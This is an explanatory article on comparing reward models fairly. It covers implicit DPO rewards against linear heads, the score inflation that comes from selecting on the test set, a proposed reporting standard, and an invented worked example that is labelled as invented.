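Later studies compared the implicit reward with an ordinary reward model. Published scores rarely show how the two compare, because the models differ in other ways. On *RMGAP*, for example, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO gets 55.4% of pairs right and a Skywork reward model also based on Llama 3.1 8B gets 68.0%, but the two were trained on different data.

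In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues removed that problem. They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback with the same loss, updating the whole model in both cases. They used the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three seeds.

| Test pairs | Linear head (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
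| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the exact words of an answer. In the simplest case, the backbone is frozen, and a training step on one pair changes a linear head's score for a new answer according to how much more its activations resemble those of the chosen answer than those of the rejected one. A paraphrase usually has similar activations, so its score rises too. The implicit reward changes through token probabilities, which must sum to one at each position. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, "Absolutely" becomes less likely there, although it means much the same.

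In one small experiment, researchers trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four fixed phrasings of each. The linear head and the implicit reward both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear head still scored 100%, but the implicit reward scored about 2%, meaning it preferred the disagreeing answer in nearly all of them.

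Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must both generate good answers and recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the linear head. The policy never generated a correct route, so recognising an answer evidently doesn't require being able to generate it.

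The claim that "implicit rewards generalise worse" is accurate for new wordings of familiar material but not for new subjects, where the implicit reward leads by 10 points (last row of the table). The team leaves the reason open. When they trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of reward were close to chance on chat and code. These accuracies don't show whether DPO or a pipeline with a reward model produces the better policy, so choosing between them requires comparing the two finished policies' answers.

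### Picking the winner on the test set

Even with equal backbones and data, a researcher can make a method look better by trying several settings and reporting the best test score. Suppose 12 settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The highest of 12 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score overstates that setting's accuracy by about 1.1 points on average. With 3 settings the average overstatement is 0.6 points, and with 50 it is 1.6.

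Reporting only the best of 12 runs tends to inflate a new method's score. If the standard method had only one run, all of that inflation looks like an improvement. If the standard method's score is also the best of 12, the inflation cancels on average and the comparison is fair, though both scores are too high. Choosing which of several benchmarks or subsets to feature has a similar effect.

The bonus comes from luck with the seed and luck with the test items. A lucky seed can produce a better reward model, which a developer who only wants that one model can keep, but the next person to use the method will not get the same seed. Luck with the test items raises the score without making the model better. Choosing the setting on validation pairs, retraining with new seeds, and then using the test pairs once corrects for both. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026),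 a paper on optimisation theory, is a good example. It selects settings with one seed, reports results from three others, and warns readers not to treat differences below about 0.02 in its main results table as significant.

Researchers can also test a method's lead by choosing the competing methods' settings on the test data. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) proposes a way to choose which comparisons to show a user, and measures how much of the excess regret of random choices each method removes. One competing method removed 22% with settings chosen on separate development data and 32% with settings chosen on the evaluation data. Some of that increase may come from a better fit to the new users, and some is luck. Even with this advantage, the best competing method removed 34%, compared with 48% for the proposed method, so poor tuning of the competing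 methods can't explain the lead.

### What papers report

Evidence about reporting practice comes mainly from individual papers. *Joint Reward Modeling*, a recent one, reports its comparisons fairly well. Its main table shows a 5.9-point lead over the next-best reward model for image editing, but the two appear to have different backbones, and an appendix adds a version with a matching backbone. A second table is more informative because it compares models with the same 200,000 training samples and the same architecture. Adding written explanations to training raises accuracy from 79.2% to 85.1%, while shuffling the explanations among the samples lowers it to 68.3%, so the gain depends on their content. The table also gives the improvement in policies trained with most of these reward models. It doesn't give the spread between runs, so readers can't tell how much the 5.9-point gain from explanations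 would change with another seed.

Checklists leave a lot to the people who fill them in. One that some machine-learning papers include has a question on whether error bars are "suitably and correctly defined". Its guidelines call for the source of the variation, the method of calculation, and whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) answers in detail. Its ± values are standard deviations across seeds, its intervals come from 5,000 bootstrap resamples of the problems, and it labels a result with only two seeds as descriptive. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) answers the same question by saying it left out error bars where they made no sense or would clutter the plots. The question also doesn't cover how many settings each method got or which data was used to choose the winner.

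### A reporting standard

The following list is specific to comparisons of reward models.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Source and number of training, validation and test pairs, and which of them chose the settings | Overlap with the test pairs, or selection on them, inflates the score |
| Backbone checkpoint, frozen or trained, layer and pooling rule | A different backbone can change the score by 5 points, and results from frozen backbones may not carry over to full training |
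| Number and range of settings tried for each method | Tuning alone can change the score by more than 10 points |
| Every seed's score, with the mean and standard deviation | Readers can spot an outlier, a faulty seed or a best run presented as typical |
| A paired interval for the difference | Both methods face the same test items, so separate intervals hide some real differences |
| Accuracy and number of pairs for each subset | A gain in one subject can conceal a loss in another |
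| Accuracy by length and style | A method can gain accuracy by relying more on surface features |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | These are the answers that the reward model will have to rank |
| At least one best-of-N or reinforcement learning result, with independent judgements | Reward models of equal accuracy can produce different policies |

For methods such as DPO, the report should also give the formula for the implicit reward and name the reference model.

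Researchers are most tempted to replace the last item with another agreement statistic. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The correlation between the judge's scores and the labels greatly overstated how well the judge picked the best answer, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Accuracy on pairs avoids this error because it compares answers to the same prompt, but it covers only two answers at a time.

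Most of the list needs no extra training. The additional seeds and the optimisation run take the most compute. A researcher with enough compute for only one run per method can still publish a useful comparison of two trained models, but should not describe it as a comparison of methods.

### One comparison reported twice

Here is an invented result as a paper might usually report it:

> Our new loss reaches 78.0% test accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the standard Bradley-Terry loss, an improvement of 3.0 points.

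The researchers first ran the standard loss once with default settings, but tried 12 settings for the new loss and reported the one with the highest test score. They now repeat the comparison with 12 settings for each loss. They choose the best setting for each loss on 2,000 validation pairs, then retrain with it using five new seeds.

| | Bradley-Terry loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 8B chat model, all weights trained | Same |
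| Head | Last layer, last token | Same |
| Training pairs | 40,000, split from the test by prompt | Same |
| Test accuracy by seed (%) | 75.5, 77.0, 76.0, 77.3, 76.2 | 77.6, 76.1, 77.1, 76.0, 77.2 |
| Mean and standard deviation (%) | 76.4 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.7 |
| Chat, 1,000 pairs (%) | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Mathematics, 600 pairs (%) | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Safety, 400 pairs (%) | 84.5 | 82.0 |
| Chosen answer longer, 1,200 pairs (%) | 82.0 | 86.0 |
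| Chosen answer shorter, 800 pairs (%) | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Policy's own answers, 1,000 pairs (%) | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| Best-of-16, share of 500 comparisons won (%) | 55 | 45 |

Tuning the standard loss raised its score by 1.4 points. The new loss's score fell by 1.2 points when the researchers stopped selecting on the test set and used new seeds. The remaining difference is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.7 that accounts for variation across both seeds and test prompts.

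The two losses tie overall, but the new one changes what the reward model learns. The model trained with it does better on chat and worse on mathematics and safety. The gap in accuracy between pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter has grown from 14 points to 23, so this model probably relies more on length. On the policy's own answers, the difference is −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 0.8, which is inconclusive. People who compared the best-of-16 selections without knowing their source preferred those of the new loss 45% of the time, with an interval from 41% to 49%.

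The researchers would now have to write a different summary:

> With equal tuning and five seeds per method, we found no clear difference in test accuracy between the new loss and the Bradley-Terry loss. Models trained with the new loss appear to have a stronger bias towards longer answers, and people liked their best-of-16 selections slightly less.
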